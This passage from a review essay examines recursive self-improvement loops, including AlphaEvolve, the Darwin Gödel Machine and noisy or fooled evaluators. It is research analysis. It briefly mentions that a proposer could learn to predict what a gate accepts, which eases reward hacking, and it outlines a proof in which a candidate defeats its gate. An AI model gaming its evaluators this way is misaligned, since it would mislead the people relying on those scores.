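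This is probably because human experts had already defined a space in which most designs were reasonable, so there was little left for a clever search to find. Random search does much worse where good candidates are rare. In another of Schmidhuber's mazes, an agent that chose its moves at random never reached the goal in a billion steps, while a systematic search through short programs solved it in about 97 million. The random agent also had no instruction for making loops, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of systematic search. The success of a self-improvement loop is therefore weak evidence for its selection rule until someone compares the loop with one that proposes the same kinds of changes but doesn't build on the winners.

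### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, passes a test of this kind. It evolves computer programs, and a language model writes the mutations. A user supplies a working but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

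1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs and their scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes edits to the parent, usually as pieces of code to find and their replacements. The original system used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to supply many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small or easy tests. Only candidates that do well enough go on to harder ones, which saves computing time when a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of it.
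4. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, where they can become parents.

The database is designed to keep varied programs as well as good ones. It borrows from two older methods, one that evolves several populations separately and one that keeps the best program of each kind instead of only the best overall. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it does something unusual, and may later lead to a better one. SICA always edits its highest-scoring version, so it never builds on a weaker but unusual one. Users can also score programs on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even on the measure they cared about most, perhaps because the model saw more varied programs.

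The researchers tested AlphaEvolve with individual parts removed. In the version without evolution, the model received the same initial program every time, so it couldn't build on good candidates. This version did worse on both test problems, faster matrix multiplication and sphere packing. Using only a small language model also worsened results on matrix multiplication. The averages come from only three runs per setting, but they suggest that selection and a more capable model each helped. A comparison with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, supports the same conclusion. FunSearch used small models, needed millions of samples and evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples and could evolve hundreds of lines.

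### Exact and noisy evaluators

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The new method can be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices, so multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take about 12% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes.

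The final algorithm can be checked exactly, because AlphaEvolve rounded each number in it to a whole or half number, and anyone can multiply out the formula to confirm that it gives the right product. AlphaEvolve found the formula indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such formulas. It scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number from different random starting points. This score is noisy, so AlphaEvolve could overlook a promising search program through bad luck, but the exact check would still reject a wrong formula.

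The same applies to most of the mathematical problems. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, which a computer can verify by checking every distance. The previous record was 592.

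Google's data centers are harder to evaluate. Each incoming job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one is left with the other unused. AlphaEvolve evolved a function that scores each machine able to run the job. If the job would take a fraction $c$ of the machine's free processor capacity and $m$ of its free memory, the function is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

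and the machine with the highest score is preferred. A job that would take a quarter of each on one machine scores −2.5 there. On another machine, where it would take half the processor capacity but a tenth of the memory, it scores −5.8. The function therefore favours machines where the job uses up both resources evenly.

A simulator scored the candidates on past workloads, and the researchers then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. A simulator can be biased as well as noisy, so the best evidence came from measurements made after Google deployed the function throughout its data centers. They confirmed the simulated gain, showing that the function recovered, on average, idle capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Correctness was not at risk, because the function only ranks machines that can already run the job.

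For the code used to train Gemini, the evaluator measured running time on real chips. The task was to decide how to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which affects speed but not the calculation. Timings vary with the hardware and the input, so half of the matrix shapes collected from users guided the search and the other half was held out for testing. The evolved rule made this part of the code 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

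Correctness was less certain for another piece of code, an attention routine that AlphaEvolve made 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. This test is quick but can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Stricter checks are practical at the end because only one candidate has to pass them.

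### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. One of its circuits went into the silicon. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a processor's cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Outside computing, it improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

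These examples show how widely the method applies, but they are little evidence of how often it succeeds. Google DeepMind selected its most significant results and does not report how many attempts failed. The earlier set of mathematical problems is more informative about the success rate because it includes those where AlphaEvolve only matched the record.

Other groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With the same settings and budget, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems. The approach therefore doesn't depend on anything only Google has, though the comparison with AlphaEvolve used published scores and not equal budgets. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the method to speeding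 up code that computes on encrypted data. There, a program returns to the database only if it is correct and ranks highly.

### What these systems leave fixed

AlphaEvolve can rewrite much of a program, but a person decides what counts as better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Designing one can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for automatic scoring rules out tasks that require manual experiments.

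The search procedure mostly stays fixed too. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, and removing this ability made it worse at finding matrix algorithms, but its rules for storing and choosing programs don't change. Steunebrink deliberately shields his system's controller, which turns knowledge and goals into actions, from self-modification. *Hyperagents* argues that fixed, hand-built parts like these limit how fast a system can improve.

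One could try to automate the evaluator as well. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Veritas* that existing loops all use evaluators that people prepared beforehand. Their system writes evaluators for tasks that lack them, and they improved it with a loop of its own. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed an edit to the system, and the loop kept four of these edits. It chose them by checking the system's evaluators against official ones, so it still relied on evaluators from outside the loop. Trial and selection can improve almost any component, as long as something else can judge the result.

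### Optimization or self-improvement?

A critic could accept these results but deny that they involve self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve itself mostly stays the same. Engineers have optimized programs automatically for decades without calling it self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if the revised system takes part in further improvement, and most uses of AlphaEvolve don't meet that condition.

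The work on Gemini's training code comes closer to self-improvement, since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits. But the feedback loop is weak. If making one part of the code 23% faster saves 1% of training time, that part took up only about 5% of the total, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. Faster training also improves the model that writes the edits only if developers use the time saved to train a better one.

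Trial and selection can work on any component that an evaluator can score, including the one that proposes changes. Evolution produced DNA repair and sexual reproduction, which both changed how later variation arose. In a second version of the success-story experiments, Schmidhuber and his co-authors made the system's learning strategy part of the behaviour it could modify, so the same test applied to changes in how it learned. Coding agents that edit their own code extend the idea to language models. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls the Gödel machine's requirement for proof impractical and replaces it with measured performance.

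The reply holds in principle, but scoring a proposer takes much more work than scoring a program. A researcher can score a scheduling function as soon as the simulator has run, but to score a method of improvement, they have to let it improve something and then measure the result. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out a fair test in which the old and new methods start from the same learner with the same resources, and the better method is the one that produces the better-performing learner. If each method tries 100 candidates, one comparison requires 200 candidate evaluations, and chance affects the outcome of both runs. The evidence for trial and selection is therefore strongest where the loop improves a product with an exact evaluator and weakest where it improves the process of improvement itself.

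## The case that imperfect evaluation limits the loop

Trial and selection works well when the evaluator can pick out the one useful change in a hundred. Real evaluators make mistakes, and sceptics argue that these mistakes cap how far a system can improve itself. This could mean at least three things. The loop might have a fixed ceiling, a level it cannot pass however long it runs. Each gain might take more work to find than the one before, so that progress slows but no level is out of reach. Or the loop might accept so many harmful changes that the system gets worse. A designer needs to know which of these applies, because a larger benchmark can help when gains become harder to find, but it cannot raise a fixed ceiling.

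### The gain from selecting under noise

Suppose that in each round a proposer produces $N$ candidates and the loop keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true effects, in percentage points relative to the incumbent, have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The benchmark adds a random error with standard deviation $e$ to each effect. For simplicity, assume that effects and errors are independent and normally distributed.

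The measured effects then have a spread of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. On average, the best of $N$ lies $i$ spreads above the mean, where $i$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100). The winner therefore appears to improve on the incumbent by

$$m + i\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

Only part of its lead over the average candidate is real. True differences account for a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the variance in measured effects, and with normal distributions the same fraction of the lead is real on average. The expected true gain is then

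$$m + i\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this relationship for self-improving language models. The relationship is a form of the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Take a proposer whose average change costs 1 point ($m=-1$), with a spread of 2 points between changes. On 60 tasks, the noise in each candidate's score is about 6.5 points. (The incumbent's own error shifts every candidate's margin equally, so it does not affect which one wins.)

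| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Noise | Winner's apparent gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6.5 | 9.5 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 600 | 2.0 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 6.5 | 16.1 | +0.5 |

With ten candidates and 60 tasks, the winner seems nearly 10 points better than the incumbent but is on average slightly worse. Requiring it to outscore the incumbent hardly helps, because the best of ten would do so about nine times in ten. In the last two rows of the table, which both use 6,000 task attempts, testing ten candidates carefully works better than testing a hundred roughly.

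### The winner's inflated score

Statisticians call the gap between the winner's apparent and true gain the winner's curse. It is easiest to see when no proposal helps at all, a case that Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyse. Their loop scores the initial system and then $N$ proposals that are exactly as good, and accepts a proposal whenever it beats the incumbent's recorded score. The $k$-th system has a $1/k$ chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of acceptances is

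$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

Suppose all candidates are equally good and the loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current best. On average, it will accept 2.9 of 25 proposals, or 6.5 of 1,000. After 99 proposals, the recorded score is on average 2.5 standard errors higher than at the start. On a benchmark of 60 tasks, where the system solves about half, that is a rise of about 16 points, although the system has not improved. The calculation assumes independent errors. Real candidates are often variants of one system tested on the same tasks, so they share some of their errors and the inflation is usually smaller.

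Hu and Tang measured the score inflation in working loops. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop chose among them using a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items. Hu and Tang then tested the results on 600 other items. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those 600 items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

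The reported gains were more misleading when the starting instruction was already good. With 16 items, they averaged 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on banking queries, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8. Each average comes from only four runs, so the small held-out gains are uncertain, but the gap between reported and held-out gains with 16 items is large.

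Researchers can avoid reporting inflated scores by testing the final system on tasks that the loop never used. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that only 60% included such a test and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results. An AI assistant coded the studies for those figures. When people coded a random sample, the figures were 45% and 14%.

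### When noise slows progress and when it stops it

If the average proposal is harmless, so that $m$ is zero or positive, the expected gain is positive at any level of noise, and a noisy benchmark slows the loop but does not stop it. If the average proposal does harm, selection has to make up for that harm. For the ten candidates in the example, the break-even point is about 74 tasks, and with fewer than that the system is expected to get worse.

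The loop probably needs more tasks to break even as the system improves. Once the easy gains are gone, useful changes tend to be smaller, and a change is more likely to break something that works. If the spread of true effects falls from 2 points to 1 while the average stays at −1, the loop needs about 1,800 tasks to break even instead of 74.

The three senses of a cap can therefore describe the same process under different conditions. A loop with a fixed benchmark has a ceiling where the gains from selection just offset the harm done by the average proposal. A designer can raise that ceiling by continuing to enlarge the benchmark, but this takes more and more resources. A system that starts above the ceiling tends to decline toward it.

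A stricter gate can do better than always keeping the best scorer. When the incumbent's true success rate is known accurately, the expected gain is highest if the loop accepts a winner only when its measured gain exceeds

$$-m\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

With 60 tasks, this threshold is 10.6 points. A winner would pass it in just over a third of rounds, and the loop would gain about 0.1 points per round instead of losing 0.1. So random noise need not stop a loop in principle, although it can make progress extremely slow. In practice, a designer has to estimate $m$ and $s$, and Hu and Tang's version of this gate did not beat simple selection over whole runs.

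However, more tasks do not reduce bias. If the evaluator's biases for and against different kinds of change have a spread of more than 5.8 points across candidates, the example loop cannot break even by keeping the best scorer, no matter how many tasks it uses, until someone improves the evaluator.

Real loops can have much more favourable numbers than the example. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) estimated them from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. An edit changed the score by 1.1 points on average, with a spread of 7.2. In a variant that always continued from its latest working agent, whatever its score, the spread was 3.3. If the edits in that variant had no real effect, its spread was all noise. Subtracting that variance from the main run's leaves a real spread of about 6.4 points, so nearly four fifths of the variance between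 edits was real. Noise was therefore not the main obstacle, at least to raising the score on those tasks.

He then simulated the main run with edits whose true effects averaged zero. Selection alone raised the best score from 20% to a median of 51%, close to the 50% that the actual system reached. The variant without selection never got above 23.3% in 80 attempts. The average effect of an edit in the main run also fell by about 2 points every ten generations, a sign that gains were running out.

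Hu and Tang's loops revised a one-sentence instruction, which left less to improve than a coding agent's whole codebase. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and the task, and the average rewrite made it worse in every setting. A short instruction may be nearly as good as it can get after one revision.

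### Decline through accepted errors

Suppose every candidate is 1 point worse than the incumbent, and the loop draws 60 fresh tasks each round. The top scorer among ten candidates would still outscore the incumbent by chance in nearly nine rounds out of ten. The system would lose about 0.9 points per round, even though every accepted change looked like an improvement.

Most loops reuse the same tasks, so an incumbent that won through luck keeps its inflated score. If its true success rate is 50% but it scored 58%, a candidate has to score more than 58% to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It blocks some harmful changes but also useful ones, so the loop is more likely to stall than to decline.

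The experimental evidence for decline is mixed. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a separate language model proposed edits to the prompts of small models when no substantial improvement was available. The small models' answers varied by chance, and a loop that kept any prompt with a higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. A loop that kept only changes that passed a statistical test accepted almost none and avoided the loss.

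Hu and Tang had seen a similar decline on banking queries in exploratory runs, so they repeated the experiment with a plan fixed in advance. Over eight runs, the loops ended on average 0.6 points below where they started, with a standard error of 0.7, while the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points. Decline can clearly happen, but so far there is better evidence that loops stall while their scores keep rising.

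### The drift barrier in evolution

Natural selection has a similar limit on what it can refine. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. One answer is Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis. As an organism copies its DNA more accurately, each further improvement brings a smaller advantage. Eventually the advantage is so small that selection matters less than genetic drift, the effect of chance on which individuals leave descendants. The mutation rate then stops falling, and it stops at a higher level in small populations, where chance has a larger effect.

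Lynch (2018), in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, gives a model that shows how much population size matters. Mutation aside, the long-run probability that a population has a particular trait value is proportional to

$$\bar{W}^{\,2N_e}$$

where $\bar{W}$ is the average fitness at that value and $N_e$ is the effective population size, a measure of how strong drift is. Consider a trait value that lowers fitness by one part in a million. With $N_e = 10^5$, typical of multicellular organisms, a population would have this value about 82% as often as the best one. With $N_e = 10^9$, typical of bacteria, it would almost never have it.

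The broad pattern across species fits the hypothesis. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026), mutation rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled organisms with huge populations than in vertebrates, which have much smaller ones. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, also found lower rates in species with larger populations, using direct estimates from 14 species. It is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals or other vertebrates. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) lists two other influences on the rate: the occasional benefit of a mutation, and the energy and time that accurate copying takes.

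The number of tasks in a benchmark plays roughly the role of population size in evolution, since more tasks let selection detect smaller advantages. To detect an advantage half as large, a benchmark needs four times as many tasks, while evolution needs only about twice the population. However, unlike a species, which cannot choose its population size, a benchmark's designer can add tasks.

Genetic drift limits how precisely selection can tune a trait, but it did not prevent evolution from producing eyes or brains, and human brains evolved in a lineage with a fairly small effective population, where drift is stronger. Similarly, a loop with noisy evaluation may fail to find the last half point of improvement in an editing tool but still detect a new tool that is worth ten points.

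### No automatic gate is perfect

Even a noiseless evaluator has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else, if the gate must always reach a decision and candidates may refer to the gate itself.

In the proof, a program is good if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. The incumbent outputs 0, so any good program is an improvement. The proposer writes a candidate that contains the gate's code and a description of itself, which it uses to run the gate on itself. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than the incumbent. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

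Even a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals can fail for the same reason. Nor can a gate that flips coins give the right answer at least two thirds of the time for every candidate. If it could, another program could go through every possible sequence of flips and choose the more likely answer. That program would be a perfect gate with no randomness, which the proof has ruled out. Hiding the gate's code can stop a particular proposer from writing the candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists, and the gate's decisions gradually reveal how it works. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

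This result is a weak argument for a cap on self-improvement. A gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept endlessly many others. Moser and colleagues show that this is true of gates that require proof, like the Gödel machine's. Such gates never accept a non-improvement if their axioms are true, and they always miss infinitely many improvements. The candidate in the proof is also highly artificial. A more realistic concern is that a proposer learns to predict what the gate will accept, which makes reward hacking easier.

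### What bounded tests restore

Moser and colleagues also show how a designer can restore a guarantee by limiting the time for each test, the number of proposals, and the time for generating each one. The gate can then test every proposal and return the first that scores higher than the incumbent within the test's time limit. Among the proposals it has tested, it never accepts one that doesn't score higher within that limit, and never misses one that does. The self-referential trick no longer works, because a candidate that runs the gate inside itself exceeds its own time limit and scores 0.

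However, this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while making the system worse. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the first agent solves them all, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to do another. After ten updates, the agent's score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. This happens without any cheating or noise. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping routine tests short and occasionally adding one with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

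The guarantee also assumes that the gate can calculate the score exactly. If the agent's success depends on chance, or if the tasks are a sample from a larger set that the designer cares about, the statistical problems return.

### Better search and wider reach

A checker that never makes a mistake can still limit the loop, because it determines which solutions count. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) separates two reasons why a system might solve more tasks after an update. It may find acceptable solutions more often, or it may solve tasks that had no acceptable solution under the old rules. Lu uses "native reach" for the tasks a system can solve under its default settings, and "closure frontier" for those it can solve under any settings the rules permit.

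Lu illustrates this with an agent that repairs small programs. Each program combines eight binary inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one output remains. This takes seven operations, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1). The agent starts with all seven set to AND and has to match a table of correct outputs it cannot see. A checker compares the outputs for all 256 possible inputs, so it never accepts a wrong program.

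When the agent was free to change all seven operations, trying programs one by one took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker. In another version, the checker returned an input on which the program had failed, and the agent skipped any program that would fail on an input it had already seen. This took about 10 calls, though the agent still did some work to rule out the programs it skipped. Both versions could solve exactly the same 2,187 tasks. Across all 36,864 paired runs, including those with smaller programs and tighter permissions, feedback made the search faster but did not let the agent solve any additional tasks.

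Changing the agent's permissions raised the frontier. By default the agent could alter one operation, which was enough to solve 3 tasks. The original rules let it alter up to four, the ones that read the inputs directly, which made 81 tasks solvable. Making four the default would widen the native reach from 3 to 81 but leave the frontier at 81. The frontier rose to 2,187 only when the agent was allowed to change all seven operations. One of the added tasks is to output 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. No search could have solved it under the old rules, where the final operation had to be AND. If the first four inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn zeros into 0, so the last four inputs produce 0 and the final AND outputs 0.

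Repeating an unreliable check and taking the majority vote makes the result more reliable, but the checker still recognizes only the same solutions as before. If a checker passes a certain wrong answer a quarter of the time, the majority of three independent checks passes it 16% of the time. (Accepting the answer if any one check passes it would raise the error to 58%.) Voting also doesn't correct a model judge that makes the same mistake every time.

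Lu's distinction gives the clearest case of a fixed limit. If the checker and permissions do not change, a loop cannot get credit for anything beyond them, however good its search becomes. But the limit may be very high. A proof checker can accept proofs of theorems nobody has thought of yet, and AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluators accepted constructions better than any people had found. The limit is therefore a more immediate problem for a loop with a narrow test suite.

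In some fields, a self-improvement loop has almost no way to check its work. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted 55 loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how hard it is to check work in them. All but two of the loops were in fields where running tests, a simulation or reproducing a known result could settle whether an answer was right. Economics, clinical decisions, history and philosophy had no loops, and law had one narrow example, although language models answer factual questions in these fields fairly well. Commercial demand for coding tools may explain part of the pattern. But the census grew by 33 loops in August 2026, and all the new ones were in fields where a simulation or an easier check was enough.

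## Whether self-modifying agents become better at modifying themselves

A loop's score can rise even if its agent never gets better at editing itself, because selection keeps whichever edits happen to help. Good's argument depends on later versions making better edits than the first version could have made. Few experiments have tested this by having an old and a new version edit the same agent, and much of the evidence is indirect.

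### Scoring the improver or scoring the agent

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), by Zelikman and three colleagues, describes an early loop built on language models that directly scored the ability to improve things. It centers on an improver, a short program that takes a piece of code and a function for scoring it, and returns a better version of the code. The first improver asks a language model for several candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

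An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself if it has a way to score improvers. STOP uses a "meta-utility", which measures how good other programs are after the improver has worked on them. Each round is then

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

where $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $\hat{u}$ is the meta-utility and $L$ is the language model. The old improver receives its own code as the program to improve. Zelikman and his co-authors offered two intuitions in support of the method: an improver that is good at improving other programs is probably good at improving itself, and selecting the best result of a single round may also help over many rounds.

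The meta-utility takes a lot of computation, because each score requires the improver to do a whole set of improvement jobs. SICA uses less by scoring the agent only as a programmer. In the results Robeyns and colleagues report, the agent's skills grew unevenly. By round 14, its SWE-bench score had risen to 53%, and its accuracy on the file-editing exercise had risen from 82% to 94%. Its score on competition problems rose only from 65% to 67%, and its score on finding definitions in a codebase fell from 35% to 34%. Editing files and repairing large projects are close to what an agent does when it changes its own code, so SICA may well have become better at modifying itself. But these benchmarks don't directly measure the quality of its edits to itself.

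### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the same bet that a better programmer is a better self-editor. Unlike SICA, it does not always edit its best version. It starts from one deliberately simple agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Each of its 80 rounds produces one new agent in four steps:

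1. The loop picks a parent from the archive of all working agents so far.
2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. (On SWE-bench, some rounds use a goal that the designers wrote instead, such as avoiding empty answers.)
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

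The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. The gate is therefore very lenient, and most of the selection happens when the loop picks parents. An agent that solves a share $s$ of its tasks and already has $c$ working children is chosen with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s-0.5))}{1+c}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight is 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20%. The loop therefore keeps returning to agents that look unpromising. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, did worse than their own parents.

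The best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so testing on the full benchmark removed some of the upward bias from selecting the highest scorer. The agents had acquired tools for viewing and replacing selected lines, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one.

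A score of 50% was competitive with the best open-source agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but it was soon out of date. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems on SWE-bench Verified had already passed 50% by late 2024 and passed 70% by late 2025. The DGM's initial agent was also very basic, so many of its gains came from rediscovering features that human designers already used. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

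### Transfer and ablations

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements depended on the language model or benchmark used in the search. They replaced the model or the benchmark and compared the initial agent with the best evolved one:

| Test | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
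| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, so the improvements to its harness were fairly general. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages. These results are good evidence that the loop produced better agents, but they could have occurred even if no version was better at modifying agents than its parent.

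The two ablations, which each removed one part of the system, are more relevant. In one, the initial agent made every edit, even after better agents existed, and the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. The other, the variant without an archive described in the previous section, never got above 23%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that both self-editing and the archive were essential for sustained progress.

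The archive's contribution looks large, but the case for self-editing rests on a gap of 11 points. The public logs contain only one run of each version on each benchmark. Even if the gap is real, it could arise because better agents think of more useful changes, or just because they break their own code less often.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

If agents that program better also modify themselves better, an agent's benchmark score should predict how well its descendants do. Wang and colleagues tested this on completed runs of SICA and the DGM. For each agent in the family tree, they compared the score the loop had used to evaluate it with the best score among its descendants. The correlations were 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 0.27 and 0.38 respectively on Polyglot. An agent's score therefore accounted for only about 7% to 19% of the variation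 in its descendants' best scores.

The correlation is weak partly because scores based on 60 or fewer tasks are noisy. But even a strong correlation would not show that agents that program better are also better at modifying themselves. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a good agent tends to have good descendants even if it is no better at self-modification than a bad one.

Wang and colleagues' own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges a potential parent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the results of everyone in the clade:

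$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and the hat marks it as an estimate. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks, while its three children solved 24, 25 and 26. Agent B solved only 24, but its children solved 30, 33 and 33. A scored higher than B, but A's clade solved 44% of the tasks and B's solved 50%, so the HGM would be more likely to have B make the next edit. Each estimate also uses 240 results instead of 60, which makes it less noisy.

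The HGM chooses parents by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's clade, and the agent with the highest draw makes the next edit. The distribution is wide when the clade has few results, so an agent sometimes gets the highest draw even though its clade has a mediocre record. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents.

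The clade measure correlated with descendants' success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, computed without the branch that contained the best descendant. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the correlation is 0.51 on SWE-bench, only slightly above SICA's 0.44, and 0.87 on Polyglot.

The name refers to a theorem in the paper that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that proofs use none of the budget, and that every edit uses one unit of it. True CMP is the expected score of the best agent that a clade will eventually produce. The HGM has only an average of past results to estimate this from, and the theorem does not establish how close to optimal the HGM is with that estimate.

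Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same initial agent, with 800 test attempts each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the initial agent solved 40%, SICA reached 50.0%, the DGM 53.3% and the HGM 56.7%. The HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, which is well within the noise. SICA also began to fail repeatedly after 360 attempts, because its prompts had become too long for the model. On Polyglot, SICA reached 25.4%, the DGM 27.1% and the HGM 30.5%. The difference in computing time is clearer. The HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench against the DGM's 1,231, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel.

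In a longer run of 8,000 attempts, the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The HGM seems to find good agents with less computation by choosing better parents. It is still unclear whether those parents were better because they edited well or because their descendants inherited good code.

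### What the edit logs show

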